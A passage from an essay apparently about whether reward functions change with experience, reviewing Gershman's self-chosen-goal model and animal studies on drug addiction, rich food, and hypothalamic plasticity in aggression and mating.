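Gershman's model goes further than any of these by letting the agent choose its own reward function. In the simplest version, the agent chooses a goal state and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in that state and 0 otherwise. A higher-level rule determines which goal it chooses. Gershman calls this rule a subjective function because it depends on the agent's own condition, including what it has already learned, and not only on an outside task.

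Not every rule would work well. If the agent always picked the goal with the highest value, it would choose the nearest easy one again and again. Gershman proposes that it should look for pleasant surprises, and choose goals by the total prediction error it can expect on the way. With the agent's value estimate V̂ held still, the terms in this sum mostly cancel, and what remains is

U = V − V̂

Here V is the reward the agent would collect and V̂ is the reward it predicted. U is high for a goal that the agent can reach but hasn't yet learned to reach. Once the agent has mastered the goal, V̂ rises to match V, U drops to 0, and the agent moves on to another goal.

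As evidence that people choose goals in this way, Gershman cites experiments in which 4- and 5-year-olds had to fetch a pencil from a wall. When adults asked for a pencil, most children took one within easy reach. When adults invited them to play a game, they tended to jump for a high one. He interprets this as the children efficiently pursuing a goal they had set themselves. But he also says that jumping is fun, and if so, a fixed reward for jumping would explain the same behaviour.

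An agent that can choose its rewards could also choose to find everything rewarding. Gershman notes that in nature this kind of bliss would be short, because an animal that enjoyed falling off cliffs wouldn't live long. His proposal has a guard of its own. If every state pays 1, the agent soon learns to expect it, and the surprise disappears. The agent could keep the surprises coming by learning more slowly, but that would cost it reward. For this second part of the guard, it has to care about reward as well as surprise, so Gershman mixes the two:

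αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

The weight α (alpha) runs from 0, where only surprise counts, to 1, where only value does.

The guard can fail when α is high or when the agent has not yet learned to expect bliss. With γ = 0.9, a state of permanent bliss has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Once the agent has fully learned to expect it, its score under the mixed formula is 10α. An honest goal three steps away that the agent has never tried, but could reach and then stay at, has a value of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Since V̂ is still 0 for this goal, it scores the full 7.29. With α = 0.5, the honest goal scores higher than bliss, 7.29 to 5, but with α = 0.8, bliss scores higher, 8 to 7.29. Before the agent has learned to expect bliss, bliss scores 10 for any α. Gershman allows for something like this in people, and suggests that differences in α might explain why some are more prone to deceive themselves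 than others.

He describes the framework as not yet a practical algorithm and leaves tests of how well it covers a large set of goals to future work. He notes that earlier machine-learning systems that learn their own training objectives mostly avoid empty objectives by tying the process to an outside measure of task performance. His agents have no outside measure, so their protection against self-deception depends on α and on a value estimate that each agent maintains itself.

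## Animal experiments on drugs and rich food

Experimenters have to infer an animal's reward function from what it works for, how much it takes and where it chooses to spend time. Two groups of researchers have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from such evidence on addictive drugs. One group holds that heavy use dulls the brain's reward system, so an addicted animal needs the drug just to feel normal. The other holds that drug use makes part of the system overreact, so the drug attracts the animal more and more strongly without giving more pleasure than before.

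### A brain current as a measure of reward

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work for weak electric shocks to certain parts of their brains. Olds had found the effect by chance. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he was using a hand-held button to give a rat brief shocks when he noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last one.

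*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a method in which a rat in a small box can step on a pedal to send a current through an electrode in its brain for up to half a second. The rat gets nothing else for pressing. With the current off, rats hit the pedal by accident about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. With the current on and the electrode in a rewarding place, they pressed at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 times at the best sites. Well-fed rats crossed a grid that painfully shocked their feet to reach the pedal, and they tolerated stronger shocks than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would tolerate for food.

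The rate of pressing was a poor measure of how rewarding the current was. At one site, a rat reached its full rate at 10 microamperes and pressed no faster at 150, every day for eight months. An experimenter who counted presses at a high current could therefore miss a large change in the animal's sensitivity. The threshold, which is the weakest current the rat will still work for, is a better measure. If a rat used to work for 20 microamperes and now needs 30, the same current has become less rewarding to it. The current doesn't fill the rat's stomach, so fullness can't explain the change.

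But a threshold applies to only one site in the brain. Olds found that hunger tripled one rat's pressing at 10 microamperes and made no difference at any other current. Another rat, with its electrode at a different site, worked for 15 microamperes when its testosterone was high but wouldn't work even for 55 when its testosterone was low. At sites where hunger increased pressing, testosterone tended to reduce it. These are examples of state dependence, and they also mean that measurements from a single electrode may miss changes in other rewards.

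### One hour of cocaine a day, or six

Researchers had long given rats access to cocaine for three hours a day or less, and the rats took steady amounts. In 1998, Serge Ahmed and George Koob tried longer sessions. *Neurobiological mechanisms in the transition from drug use to drug dependence* (Koob, Ahmed and colleagues, 2003) reviews this experiment and later ones. Twelve rats could give themselves intravenous cocaine for one hour a day, and another twelve for six hours. The one-hour rats took a low and stable amount. The six-hour rats were taking significantly more by the fifth session, and their intake kept rising over the 22 sessions. They also took more in the first hour of each session, so having more time to take the drug doesn't explain the difference. When Ahmed and Koob varied the dose, the six-hour rats took almost twice as much cocaine as the one-hour rats at every dose.

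Ahmed and Koob interpreted this as a higher set point for cocaine, but tolerance would explain doubled intake equally well. Suppose a rat takes cocaine until the total effect reaches 20 units, and each infusion supplies 2 units, so it takes 10 infusions. It will take 20 infusions if its set point doubles to 40 units or if tolerance halves the effect of each infusion. Changing the dose doesn't distinguish the two explanations as long as the rat can compensate, because halving the size of each infusion would raise the number to 40 in either case.

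A second experiment, published in 2002, used self-stimulation to look for a change in reward itself. Ahmed, Koob and two colleagues put electrodes in the rats' hypothalamus and measured their self-stimulation thresholds twice a day, 3 hours after each cocaine session and again 17 to 22 hours after it. They compared one-hour rats, six-hour rats and rats that got no cocaine. Thresholds rose from day to day only in the six-hour rats, and didn't return to normal before the next session. Within 12 days, these rats were taking almost twice as much cocaine in the first hour as the one-hour rats, and their total intake had risen from about 76 infusions a session to 125. The six-hour rats responded to the brain stimulation as quickly as the others, so they weren't simply too ill or tired to work.

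The thresholds rose before the intake did, and the rats whose thresholds rose fastest also increased their intake the most (correlation 0.78). We would expect this if a less sensitive reward system drives rats to take more cocaine. But the experimenters controlled the hours of access, not the thresholds, so some other effect of heavy cocaine use could have raised both the thresholds and the intake.

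A test dose of cocaine still lowered the six-hour rats' thresholds by as much as before, but from a higher starting point. To use invented numbers, a dose that once took the threshold from 100 down to 80 might now take it from 130 to 110. The drug's effect is just as large, but the rat on cocaine is now less sensitive than it used to be without any. In the rescaling formula, ar + b, this looks like a fall in the baseline b with no change in the multiplier a. Koob and colleagues therefore argue that ordinary tolerance can't easily explain the result.

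Another experiment, with 11 rats, suggests why the length of the session matters so much. After 10 or 20 infusions, thresholds were lower than normal 15 minutes later and back to normal within two hours. After 40, they were also lower at first, but they were above normal two hours later and still raised the next day. After 80, they were still raised two days later. The six-hour rats were taking about that many in every session, with only 18 hours to recover.

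Heroin produces a similar pattern. Rats with 11 hours of daily access increased their intake over 18 sessions. When the heroin stopped, they kept trying to get it for longer than rats with one hour of access, and once they had given up, stress was more likely to make them start again.

### Addiction as a moving baseline

In *Drug Addiction, Dysregulation of Reward, and Allostasis*, Koob and Le Moal (2001) describe addiction as a spiral in which the reward system moves further and further from its normal state. Their account extends the older opponent-process theory, according to which a drug sets off a pleasant process and the brain responds with an unpleasant one that counteracts and outlasts it. The unpleasant process dies away between doses that are far apart, but when doses are close together, what remains of the unpleasant process from one dose adds to that from the next.

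A simple calculation shows how much the spacing between doses matters. Suppose an animal's mood starts at 0, and each dose briefly raises it by 10 but leaves behind a low of 4 that halves every day. With one dose a week, the low has almost gone by the next dose. With one dose a day, the remaining lows add up to 4 just before each dose, so the drug raises the animal's mood to 6. With four doses a day, the low approaches 21, and the drug raises the animal's mood only to −11, which is worse than it felt before it ever tried the drug.

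Koob and colleagues suggest that the low has two sources, a theory set out in *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* (Koob, 2013). One is weaker signalling in the reward system. For example, after 12 hours of continuous cocaine use, levels of dopamine and serotonin fall in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that receives much of the brain's dopamine. The other is the brain's stress system, especially a signalling molecule called corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF), which rises sharply in the amygdala during withdrawal. When experimenters blocked CRF there, rats became less averse to a place where they had gone through opiate withdrawal. On this theory, an animal that starts taking the drug for pleasure later takes it to relieve the low.

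Koob and colleagues call this allostasis because they think the set point moves. The higher thresholds don't establish that, since thresholds would also rise if the set point stayed fixed and the reward system fell below it, as the competing models of addiction imply.

### How cells become less or more responsive

Tolerance can begin at the receptors a drug acts on. Morphine, for example, binds to mu-opioid receptors on the surface of a neuron, which pass a signal to proteins inside. If the morphine stays, enzymes attach phosphate groups to the receptors. A protein called arrestin then binds to them and blocks the signal, and the cell may pull some receptors inside. The same dose then activates fewer receptors and has less effect. In *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, Janbandhu, Leung and colleagues (2026) suggest that constantly eating rich food might also desensitize these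 receptors, because the brain releases its own opioids during a tasty meal. They caution that their choice of studies may have biased the review.

Tolerance can also come from a signal that opposes the drug. A surge of dopamine activates neurons in the accumbens, which then make more dynorphin, one of the brain's own opioids. Dynorphin acts mainly on kappa-opioid receptors, some of which sit on the endings of dopamine neurons and reduce dopamine release there. Janbandhu and colleagues note that researchers have linked dynorphin to unpleasant moods and to weaker effects of the other opioids. Desensitized mu receptors mainly weaken the effects of opioids, but dynorphin can reduce dopamine release from any cause, including food or company. Tolerance may therefore range from a narrow parameter change to a general rescaling of rewards.

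Drugs can also make the system more responsive by strengthening the connections that excite dopamine neurons. At these connections, other neurons release glutamate, which acts on two kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors carry most of the everyday signal. NMDA receptors let calcium into the cell if it is already active, and the calcium can make the cell add AMPA receptors at that connection. The same input then produces a larger response. In rodents, a single dose of cocaine strengthens these connections for days.

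Rich food can alter connections in the accumbens. In *Input-specific modulation of murine nucleus accumbens differentially regulates hedonic feeding*, Christoffel, Walsh and colleagues (2021) gave well-fed mice a high-fat pellet for one hour a day, and the mice came to eat about a quarter of their daily calories in that hour. After two weeks, the ratio of AMPA to NMDA current, a standard measure of a connection's strength, had almost doubled where one part of the thalamus connects to one type of accumbens neuron, and had fallen where the prefrontal cortex connects to another type. Changing the strength of such connections with light or electrical pulses lastingly changed how much fat the mice ate.

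Changes like these don't show that the reward function has changed. Byrnes counts the striatum, which includes the accumbens, as part of the system that learns from scratch, so a stronger connection there may store a higher learned value for fat.

### Tolerance that depends on the room

Some tolerance comes from learning to expect the drug. Siegel, Hinson and colleagues (1982), in *Heroin "Overdose" Death*, tested this by injecting rats with heroin in one setting and a sugar solution in another. The injections were daily for 30 days, according to the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy. The rats then received a much larger dose of heroin, half of them in each setting. According to Florida Tech's *54 Classically Conditioned Drug Tolerance*, 32 percent died in the setting where they were used to getting heroin, and 64 percent died in the setting where they had only had sugar.

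Both groups had the same history with heroin, so their receptors should have adapted equally. The more dangerous room was also familiar, since the rats had often had injections there, but it differed from the other room in not predicting heroin. *The Heroin Overdose Mystery* (Siegel, 2016) explains the deaths by Pavlovian conditioning. The body responds to heroin by counteracting its effects, and after the drug has been paired many times with the same surroundings, those surroundings trigger this response in advance. Without the usual cues, the body is unprepared for the drug. Experiments with alcohol and with the sedative pentobarbital have given similar results.

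Siegel also describes a man in Budapest who had injected heroin at home with his wife for about four years. One day in 1999 he injected alone in a public toilet for the first time, and died. He had taken about the same amount as the day before, and other people who bought from the same dealer came to no harm. One death can't prove the theory, but most overdose survivors interviewed in Newark and Barcelona also said they had overdosed in an unfamiliar setting.

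Much of an animal's tolerance to a drug can survive months or even years of abstinence. If tolerance came only from receptors adapting to the drug, we would expect it to fade once the drug was gone. A learned prediction that certain cues signal the drug could well last that long, because an animal that never meets the cues without the drug has no reason to revise it.

These experiments show that experience can produce tolerance without altering the reward function, as it did in Keramati and Gutkin's simulation with alcohol. They don't measure how much of the tolerance to a drug's pleasures is learned. Heroin kills by suppressing breathing, and the brain could anticipate that effect without counteracting the pleasure.

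### Wanting more without liking more

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed their theory of incentive sensitization in 1993. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews what has happened to it since. They distinguish "liking", the pleasure of getting something, from "wanting", the pull of the thing and its cues. In their view, dopamine drives wanting and has little to do with liking.

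Researchers measure how much rats like a taste by watching their faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring striatum. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any reward on their own, but when an experimenter put a sweet solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats did. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without any sign that they enjoyed it more.

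The theory combines this with sensitization. In some individuals, repeated doses of a drug with breaks in between increase the amount of dopamine it releases, and the increase can last for months or years. According to the theory, these individuals come to want the drug more and more, while their liking for it stays the same or declines. The extra wanting comes in bursts when they encounter something associated with the drug, and stress makes it stronger. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it remained high and stable.

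Animals can even come to want something painful. In one experiment, researchers stimulated part of the amygdala whenever rats encountered a rod that gave them electric shocks. The rats kept returning to touch the rod and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Rats that received the same stimulation with sugar pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, while rats that received it with cocaine did the opposite.

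The two systems aren't perfectly separate. Janbandhu and colleagues point out that opioids in the accumbens increase both liking and the brain's response to cues that predict reward. Dopamine, however, has consistently affected only wanting.

If liking reflects the reward signal, incentive sensitization changes how strongly predictions of reward affect behaviour but leaves the reward function unchanged. Similarly, in Redish's model, the value the agent assigns to a drug grows while the reward from it stays the same. But Redish's agent has to learn this higher value over repeated doses, whereas stress can immediately amplify a sensitized animal's wanting.

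### Evidence that separates the two accounts

If addiction is mainly a reward deficit, the urge to take drugs should be strongest soon after heavy use and fade as the deficit does, whereas if it is mainly sensitization, the urge should outlast withdrawal. In rats, craving for the drug is often greater after a month of abstinence than in the first few days. According to Robinson and Berridge, later experiments found sensitization in rats with six hours of daily access to cocaine, in both their movements and their dopamine, 30 days after the cocaine stopped. Critics had objected that such rats showed none, but Robinson and Berridge argue that tolerance hides sensitization for a few weeks and then wears off.

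The effect of dose timing is harder for the deficit theory to explain. In the calculation above, the unpleasant process fades during breaks between doses, so breaks should protect an animal from addiction. But rats given cocaine in short binges with enforced pauses, which is closer to the way many people use the drug, showed more addiction-like behaviour than rats with one or six hours of continuous access. They also showed strong sensitization.

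Direct measurements of dopamine are less consistent. Koob and colleagues report an experiment in which six-hour and one-hour rats took cocaine two days after their last regular session. Dopamine rose equally in both groups relative to the amount of cocaine in the accumbens, with no sign of sensitization or tolerance. A textbook supplement from Oxford University Press describes a 2014 experiment that instead measured brief bursts of dopamine. The bursts shrank as rats increased their intake, and L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine, reversed the increase in intake. This is good evidence that a dopamine deficit drives escalation, at least while heavy use continues.

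The role of stress is also disputed. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which stimulating CRF signals in the amygdala or accumbens made rats pursue rewards more strongly, with no sign of distress. If anything, the rats sought out the stimulation. So even where CRF contributes to relapse, the animal may not be seeking relief from distress.

The self-stimulation experiments are more ambiguous than Koob and colleagues' term "hedonic" set point implies. Pressing a lever for a current is work, and Robinson and Berridge's rats without dopamine did no work but still liked sugar. A raised threshold could therefore mean that the rats temporarily wanted the current less, not that they enjoyed it less. Filming the faces of the rats with six-hour drug access as they tasted sugar would help to settle this.

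The deficit theory seems to explain why intake climbs during heavy use, and sensitization better explains why animals relapse long after they have recovered. Both could easily be true of the same rat, since the deficit mostly lasts for days or weeks and the sensitization for months or years.

### Mice that lose interest in jelly

Research on rich food has identified neurotensin as one molecule behind such a change. In *Changes in neurotensin signalling drive hedonic devaluation in obesity*, Gazit Shimoni, Tose and colleagues (2025) gave mice a constant choice between regular chow, with 4 percent fat, and chow with 60 percent fat. The mice preferred the fatty chow and gained weight quickly. After four weeks, the researchers offered them jelly in a separate chamber. The mice ate much less of it than they had before the diet, although they only had to walk up to a cup to get it.

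The researchers traced this to neurons that run from the lateral part of the nucleus accumbens to the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain area with many dopamine neurons. In mice on regular chow, most of the recorded neurons fired faster when the animal ate jelly, but in mice on the fatty diet, none showed a significant increase.

The researchers then made the neurons in this pathway sensitive to light and used light to activate them. In mice on regular chow, activation increased eating of jelly, chocolate, peanut butter, butter and high-fat chow. It didn't change how much regular chow or water they consumed, even when they were hungry. It also didn't make them eat more butter when the butter contained quinine, which makes it bitter without changing its calories. The pathway therefore seems to promote eating for pleasure rather than for energy. In mice on the fatty diet, activating it didn't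 increase eating of any kind, even after 24 hours without food.

These neurons normally release neurotensin, a signalling molecule that excites dopamine neurons. The fatty diet reduced neurotensin gene activity to about 35 percent of normal, and the neurons released less neurotensin in both brain slices and living mice. Their basic electrical properties hadn't changed. The dopamine neurons could still respond to neurotensin when the researchers applied it directly, so the problem was a reduced supply of neurotensin.

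Further experiments showed that neurotensin was a cause of the change. In mice on regular chow, activating the pathway no longer increased jelly eating if the researchers deleted the neurotensin gene in the lateral accumbens or blocked neurotensin receptors in the midbrain. They also used a virus to make neurons in other mice produce extra neurotensin. On the fatty diet, these mice ate more jelly in the test than untreated mice. They also ate less fatty chow in their home cages, gained less weight and moved around more.

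The effects of the diet were reversible. After two weeks back on regular chow, activating the pathway increased eating again, and the mice's interest in rich food gradually returned. Neurotensin gene activity also seemed to have recovered by three weeks.

One result is evidence against a general loss of reward. The researchers used a chamber where entering one compartment switched on the light that activated the pathway. Mice on the fatty diet spent more time in that compartment, and when the researchers moved the light to the other side, the mice followed it. So activating the pathway was still rewarding even though it no longer made them eat. But the test did not compare them with mice on a different diet, so their preference could still have been weaker than in other mice.

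Gazit Shimoni and colleagues conclude that the diet makes rich food less pleasurable. But the mice went on choosing fatty chow at home, which is odd if they enjoyed it less. The researchers suggest that eating at home may have become a habit, which would continue even if the food were less enjoyable. Alternatively, jelly may have seemed poor to mice accustomed to 60 percent fat. The researchers reply that the mice's reduced interest persisted at first after they returned to regular chow. However, the same delay would occur if the mice's standard of comparison adjusted slowly, like the aspiration level in Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan's simulations.

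The timing of access may matter with food as it does with cocaine. Christoffel and colleagues gave mice fat for only an hour a day, and the mice came to eat more of it in that hour. Mice that had fat all the time lost interest in rich food when it was offered elsewhere. The foods and tests were too different to compare directly, but the difference between the mice resembles the one between rats that binge on cocaine and rats that have it for hours at a time.

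### Which kinds of change these experiments show

The loss of neurotensin is the best example here of a parameter change. It affects a single quantity, it occurred in separate groups of mice fed the same diet, and it changed their response to rich food but not to regular chow. It also lasted much longer than a bout of hunger. It is still unclear whether neurotensin is part of the reward function, because it acts on dopamine neurons, whose signals depend on learned values as well as rewards.

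The raised thresholds in rats that took cocaine look like rescaling, with a lower baseline and an unchanged response to the drug. Confirming this would require testing the rats with other rewards too. Olds found in his work on hunger and testosterone that one brain site can become more sensitive while another becomes less so, which is a reason for caution.

Sensitization also lastingly changes an internal setting, but this setting seems to control how strongly cues motivate the animal rather than how much reward it gets. The learned part of heroin tolerance requires no change in the reward function either.

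None of these experiments clearly shows learned reward content. The one in which rats sought out the shock rod comes closest, because the experimenters could apparently make the rats want almost anything. But the rod also predicted the amygdala stimulation, so the rats may only have learned the rod's value, just as they would learn the value of a light that comes before sugar.

Lever-pressing and intake can't settle such questions because both depend on more than the reward. A rat may take more cocaine because each dose is more rewarding, because each dose is less rewarding, or because it needs more to feel normal. A mouse with extra neurotensin eats more jelly in one cage and less fatty chow in another, so we can't infer from intake whether rich food has become more or less rewarding. A rat may also press a lever out of habit, or because it has learned to expect a reward that has since changed.

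Choices between several rewards are more useful. Facial reactions also help, because they don't depend on the animal's willingness to work. But both result from a long chain of processing in the brain, and a change in behaviour could begin at any point along it. To find where it begins, researchers have to look at the circuits themselves, as Gazit Shimoni and colleagues did with neurotensin.

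## Animal experiments on circuits for instinct

Byrnes has always allowed for some change in the hypothalamus and brainstem. *Value loading in the human brain*, one of his earlier essays, describes them as entirely hardcoded by the genes "to a first approximation".

He also points out that the same chemical changes at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, could adjust a simple setting in one brain region and support full-blown learning in another. So finding a synapse in the hypothalamus that changes with experience doesn't refute his view. We also need to know how many different things experience could have stored there, and whether any of them affect reward.

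### Five days of winning

A male mouse needs no training to attack an intruder, but winning makes him more inclined to do it again. In *Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP*, Stagkourakis, Spigolon and colleagues (2020) put a smaller male into the home cage of each of 138 male mice on five consecutive days. Most residents attacked sooner and for longer as the days went on, until the effect levelled off on the fourth day. They were still more aggressive than at the start three months later, the longest interval the researchers tested. About 23 percent of the residents never became aggressive, although all the mice came from the same inbred strain.

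The researchers looked for the cause in a small part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, here called the attack area. Earlier experiments had shown that activating certain cells there makes an inexperienced male mouse attack, and that he won't attack without them. These cells receive a strong input from the back of the amygdala. In mice that had become aggressive, this input had a higher ratio of AMPA to NMDA current, the same sign of a stronger connection that Christoffel and colleagues found in mice on a fatty diet. The ratio hadn't changed in mice that stayed peaceful. In four mice with implanted probes, the connection grew stronger immediately after a fight and stayed stronger.

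To find out whether the stronger connection causes the aggression, Stagkourakis and colleagues made the cells on both sides of it sensitive to light. They could then strengthen the connection by activating both sides together, or weaken it with ten minutes of slow pulses of light. Three days of strengthening made mice more aggressive in their first fight, even though they had met no other mice in the meantime. In another experiment, the researchers strengthened the connection after each day's fight. By the third day, these mice spent about 20 percent of the trial fighting, versus 11 percent for controls, but the controls had caught up by the end of training. When the researchers weakened the connection after each fight, aggression didn't rise significantly between the first day and the fifth.

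On the sixth day, each mouse met a larger male in an unfamiliar arena, where mice are usually more cautious. Mice with the strengthened connection fought for about 13 percent of the trial, compared with about 3 percent for the controls. The extra strengthening therefore had a lasting effect, even though it no longer showed in the easy fights at home.

Testosterone seems to affect which mice respond to training. The peaceful mice had slightly less of it before their first fight, and their levels didn't rise afterwards as the aggressive mice's did. When the researchers implanted testosterone pumps in six peaceful mice, all six began to attack, while none of the six with dummy pumps did. But the pumps raised testosterone to more than twice the average for trained, aggressive mice, so the result is weaker evidence that the small natural differences matter.

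These experiments clearly show that experience can alter a circuit for instinct in the hypothalamus, so the circuit isn't "hardwired" in the sense of being fixed. They also closely match Byrnes's fight counter, the connection that strengthens whenever an animal wins. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* offers some support for treating aggressiveness as a single quantity. It reports that one slowly changing pattern dominates activity in the attack area, and that a mouse moves further along it as an encounter escalates. However, this finding describes changes during an encounter rather than the effects of training.

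Later work suggests that the counter has at least two stages. The Transmitter's *Synaptic changes shape winning mice into bullies* reports that Dayu Lin's laboratory at New York University compared mice that had won fights for one, five or ten days. After five days, the attack area had extra dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where a neuron receives its inputs. After ten days, the number of spines was back to normal, but more of them had a large mushroom shape that may keep a connection's strength more stable. Only the ten-day winners stayed aggressive after a week alone. This is hard to reconcile with Stagkourakis and colleagues' mice, which stayed aggressive for months after five days of fights.

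Lin's explanation is that a single win may be luck, but ten in a row are good evidence that a mouse can fight. If she is right, evolution has built in a crude estimate of one fact, how well the animal fights, and two adjustable numbers would be enough to hold its short-term and long-term versions.

### Does winning make fighting more rewarding?

Stagkourakis and colleagues measured how soon their mice attacked and for how long. Both measures could change because an intruder triggers an attack more easily, without any change in how rewarding the mouse finds attacking. To measure reward, an experimenter has to let the mouse choose whether to have a fight at all.

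*Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* (Hashikawa, Hashikawa and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which male mice could poke their noses into a port to gain access to a weaker male. Over several weeks, most learned to prefer this port, poked it repeatedly and attacked as soon as the other mouse appeared. So male mice find at least some fights rewarding. Silencing the attack area made them poke less for a fight but not for water, and weakly stimulating it made them poke sooner. The area therefore helps to motivate the search for a fight as well as the attack.

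But the mice may poke more after weeks of training just because they have learned what the port does, like the rat that learned to value a light because sugar followed it. The fights need not have become more rewarding. Cells in the attack area began to respond to the poke only as the mice learned the task, which would fit either explanation.

Something else may change after longer winning streaks. *Neurotransmitter Genes in the Nucleus Accumbens* (2025) reports that male mice that fought and won for 20 days were more aggressive after two weeks without fights than before the break. Rats similarly crave cocaine more after a month without it, and *Altered Expression of Genes Associated with Major Neurotransmitter Systems* (2022) compares the effects of repeated winning to addiction. If the comparison holds, though, the lasting change may be in how much the mice want to fight rather than how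 much they enjoy it.

Experiments on dopamine suggest that part of the change is ordinary learning. In *Experience-dependent dopamine modulation of male aggression*, Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine cells in the midbrain strongly influence aggression in novice fighters but not in experts. They also stopped these cells from releasing dopamine into the lateral septum, a forebrain area that regulates aggression. Novices then never learned to fight, while experienced males kept fighting, according to NYU Langone's *Findings May Shed Light on Waning Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs*.

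We would expect this if dopamine teaches a mouse to fight and is no longer needed once he has learned. Dai and Lin (2025), in *Dopamine modulation of aggression*, also conclude that dopamine signals whether a fight was a good or bad experience. Byrnes counts the lateral septum as part of the striatum, and therefore as part of the brain that learns from scratch. A mouse's growing taste for fights may therefore depend on both a stronger connection in the hypothalamus and a learned value elsewhere.

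A direct test would measure how hard a mouse will work for a fight before and after a winning streak. *A critical role for cortical amygdala circuitry in shaping social encounters* describes a suitable apparatus, in which one press of a lever opens a door for 12 seconds and lets in a smaller mouse. An experimenter could increase the number of presses required until the mouse gives up, and do the same for water. Suppose he stops at 10 presses for either before the streak, but after a week of winning he makes 30 for a fight and still 10 for water. If weakening the connection in his hypothalamus reduced the presses for a fight back to 10, this would be good evidence that the connection helps determine how rewarding a fight is. Until someone does this experiment, the winning streak is an example of a parameter change in an instinct, but not clearly in a reward function.

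### Telling males from females

The attack area also takes part in mating, so its cells have to respond differently to males and females. Remedios, Kennedy and colleagues found that this difference depends on experience (*Social behaviour shapes hypothalamic neural ensemble representations of conspecific sex*, 2017). They used implanted microscopes to watch 175 to 300 cells a day in each of seven male mice. On each of three days, a mouse met five females and five males, one at a time.

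At first, many cells responded to both sexes. By the third day, males and females evoked almost entirely different patterns of activity in five of the mice, and a computer program could use that activity to identify, with nearly 100 percent accuracy, which sex had just entered the cage. The difference lasted for months. In the other two mice, the patterns never separated, and these mice neither mounted females nor attacked males.

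Smell alone wasn't enough to separate the patterns. The researchers held the visitors by the tail so that three other males could sniff them but not mount or attack them, and the patterns still overlapped after three days. After two of these males had two days of free contact, their patterns separated. In the first group, the separation had increased after the first mounting but before the first attack, so mating seemed to matter most.

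To test this, the researchers gave four inexperienced males 30 minutes with a female, and all four attacked a male intruder the next day. None of eight males without this experience attacked, even though they had three times as long. When the researchers repeated the experiment with microscopes, the patterns separated in two mice that had spent the half hour with a female and stayed mixed in two that had spent it with a male. The groups were very small, but the contrast between them is striking.

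The change looks like a substantial reorganization of this small area rather than an adjustment of a few settings. The researchers followed 455 individual cells across the three days. Almost half of the cells that preferred one sex on the third day had responded to neither sex on the first, and 42 percent of the cells active on the first day were no longer active.

But all this activity changes the outcome in only one way. Every male that mated ended up with one pattern for males and another for females, and none developed separate patterns for, say, old and young mice. The genes could specify the division between males and females in advance and leave mating to trigger it, much as puberty triggers other changes. The reorganization may also begin outside the hypothalamus, because the attack area gets its information about smells from the amygdala and neighbouring regions. If those inputs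 became more distinct, the patterns in the cells that receive them would too.

The division would show learning in Byrnes's sense only if it followed a distinction that evolution couldn't have built in. An experimenter could scent half of a group of identical males with almond and half with lemon, and make sure that only the almond ones lose. If a winner's hypothalamus came to respond differently to the two scents, the experimenter could repeat the experiment with plasticity blocked only in the hypothalamus. If the difference then failed to develop, the learning would have happened in the hypothalamus itself.

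Mice living in groups face a natural version of this problem. In The Transmitter's *Newly found hypothalamus circuits shape bullying behaviors in mice*, the neuroscientist Annegret Falkner points out that a middle-ranking mouse has to remember whom to challenge and whom to avoid. With ten neighbours, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to sort them into those two groups. If the hypothalamus stored this information, it would be doing something very different from counting wins. But Falkner says the prefrontal cortex probably helps keep track of these relationships, and that it's unclear how the information reaches the hypothalamus.

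### Cues for food

Research on the lateral hypothalamus, which scientists long regarded as a switch for feeding, challenges Byrnes most directly. Sharpe (2023), in *The cognitive (lateral) hypothalamus*, argues that the region is also critical for learning about cues that predict food, and that it opposes learning about cues that are neutral or only distantly related to food.

*The basolateral amygdala and lateral hypothalamus bias learning towards motivationally significant events* (Hoang and Sharpe, 2021) reviews the experiments behind this argument. In one, Sharpe's laboratory trained rats with a cue that preceded food, and used light to silence a group of inhibitory cells in the lateral hypothalamus during the cue but not when the food arrived. The rats ate the food as usual, but were less likely to approach the food port during the cue. They were still less likely to approach it later,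 when the cells were working again, so the silencing must have impaired learning and not just movement or attention. Silencing the cells in rats that had already learned the cue also reduced their response to it.

A second experiment used a chain of two cues. If a rat hears a tone and then sees a light, and later learns that the light leads to food, it may go to the food port when it hears the tone, although the tone has never come directly before food. When the researchers silenced the same hypothalamic cells during the pairings of the two cues, this tendency became stronger, and the same happened in rats that already knew the light meant food. So these cells normally seem to favour learning about the last cue before a meal at the expense of earlier ones.

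Neither experiment shows where the rat stores what it has learned. Silencing the cells would impair learning whether they stored the link between cue and food or sent a signal that another region needed to store it. Hoang and Sharpe suggest that the lateral hypothalamus may not learn the link itself. In their proposal, the amygdala signals what the cue predicts, and the hypothalamus determines whether this is relevant to the animal's current needs. They point out that the amygdala becomes active after a single day of training and the hypothalamus only in later sessions.

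Byrnes could easily accept that version, since judging whether food matters to a hungry rat is the kind of job he assigns to the hypothalamus. It would be harder for him to accept that the hypothalamus stores the links itself, because a rat can learn to associate food with almost any sound, light or smell. An experimenter could decide between these views by preventing the connections onto these cells from strengthening, for example by removing their NMDA receptors, while leaving the cells able to fire. If the rats still learned new cues normally, the memory would have to be somewhere else. If they failed to learn them, and if different cells in normal rats came to respond to different arbitrary cues, Byrnes would be wrong about this part of the hypothalamus.

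Even then, the reward function might be unchanged. Hoang and Sharpe report that the hypothalamic cells send the midbrain an expectation of reward, which prevents a prediction error when the food arrives. In the equation for δ, that expectation corresponds to V(s), the learned value, not to r. Byrnes could therefore be wrong about where the brain learns without this being a new problem for a designer who relies on a fixed reward function.

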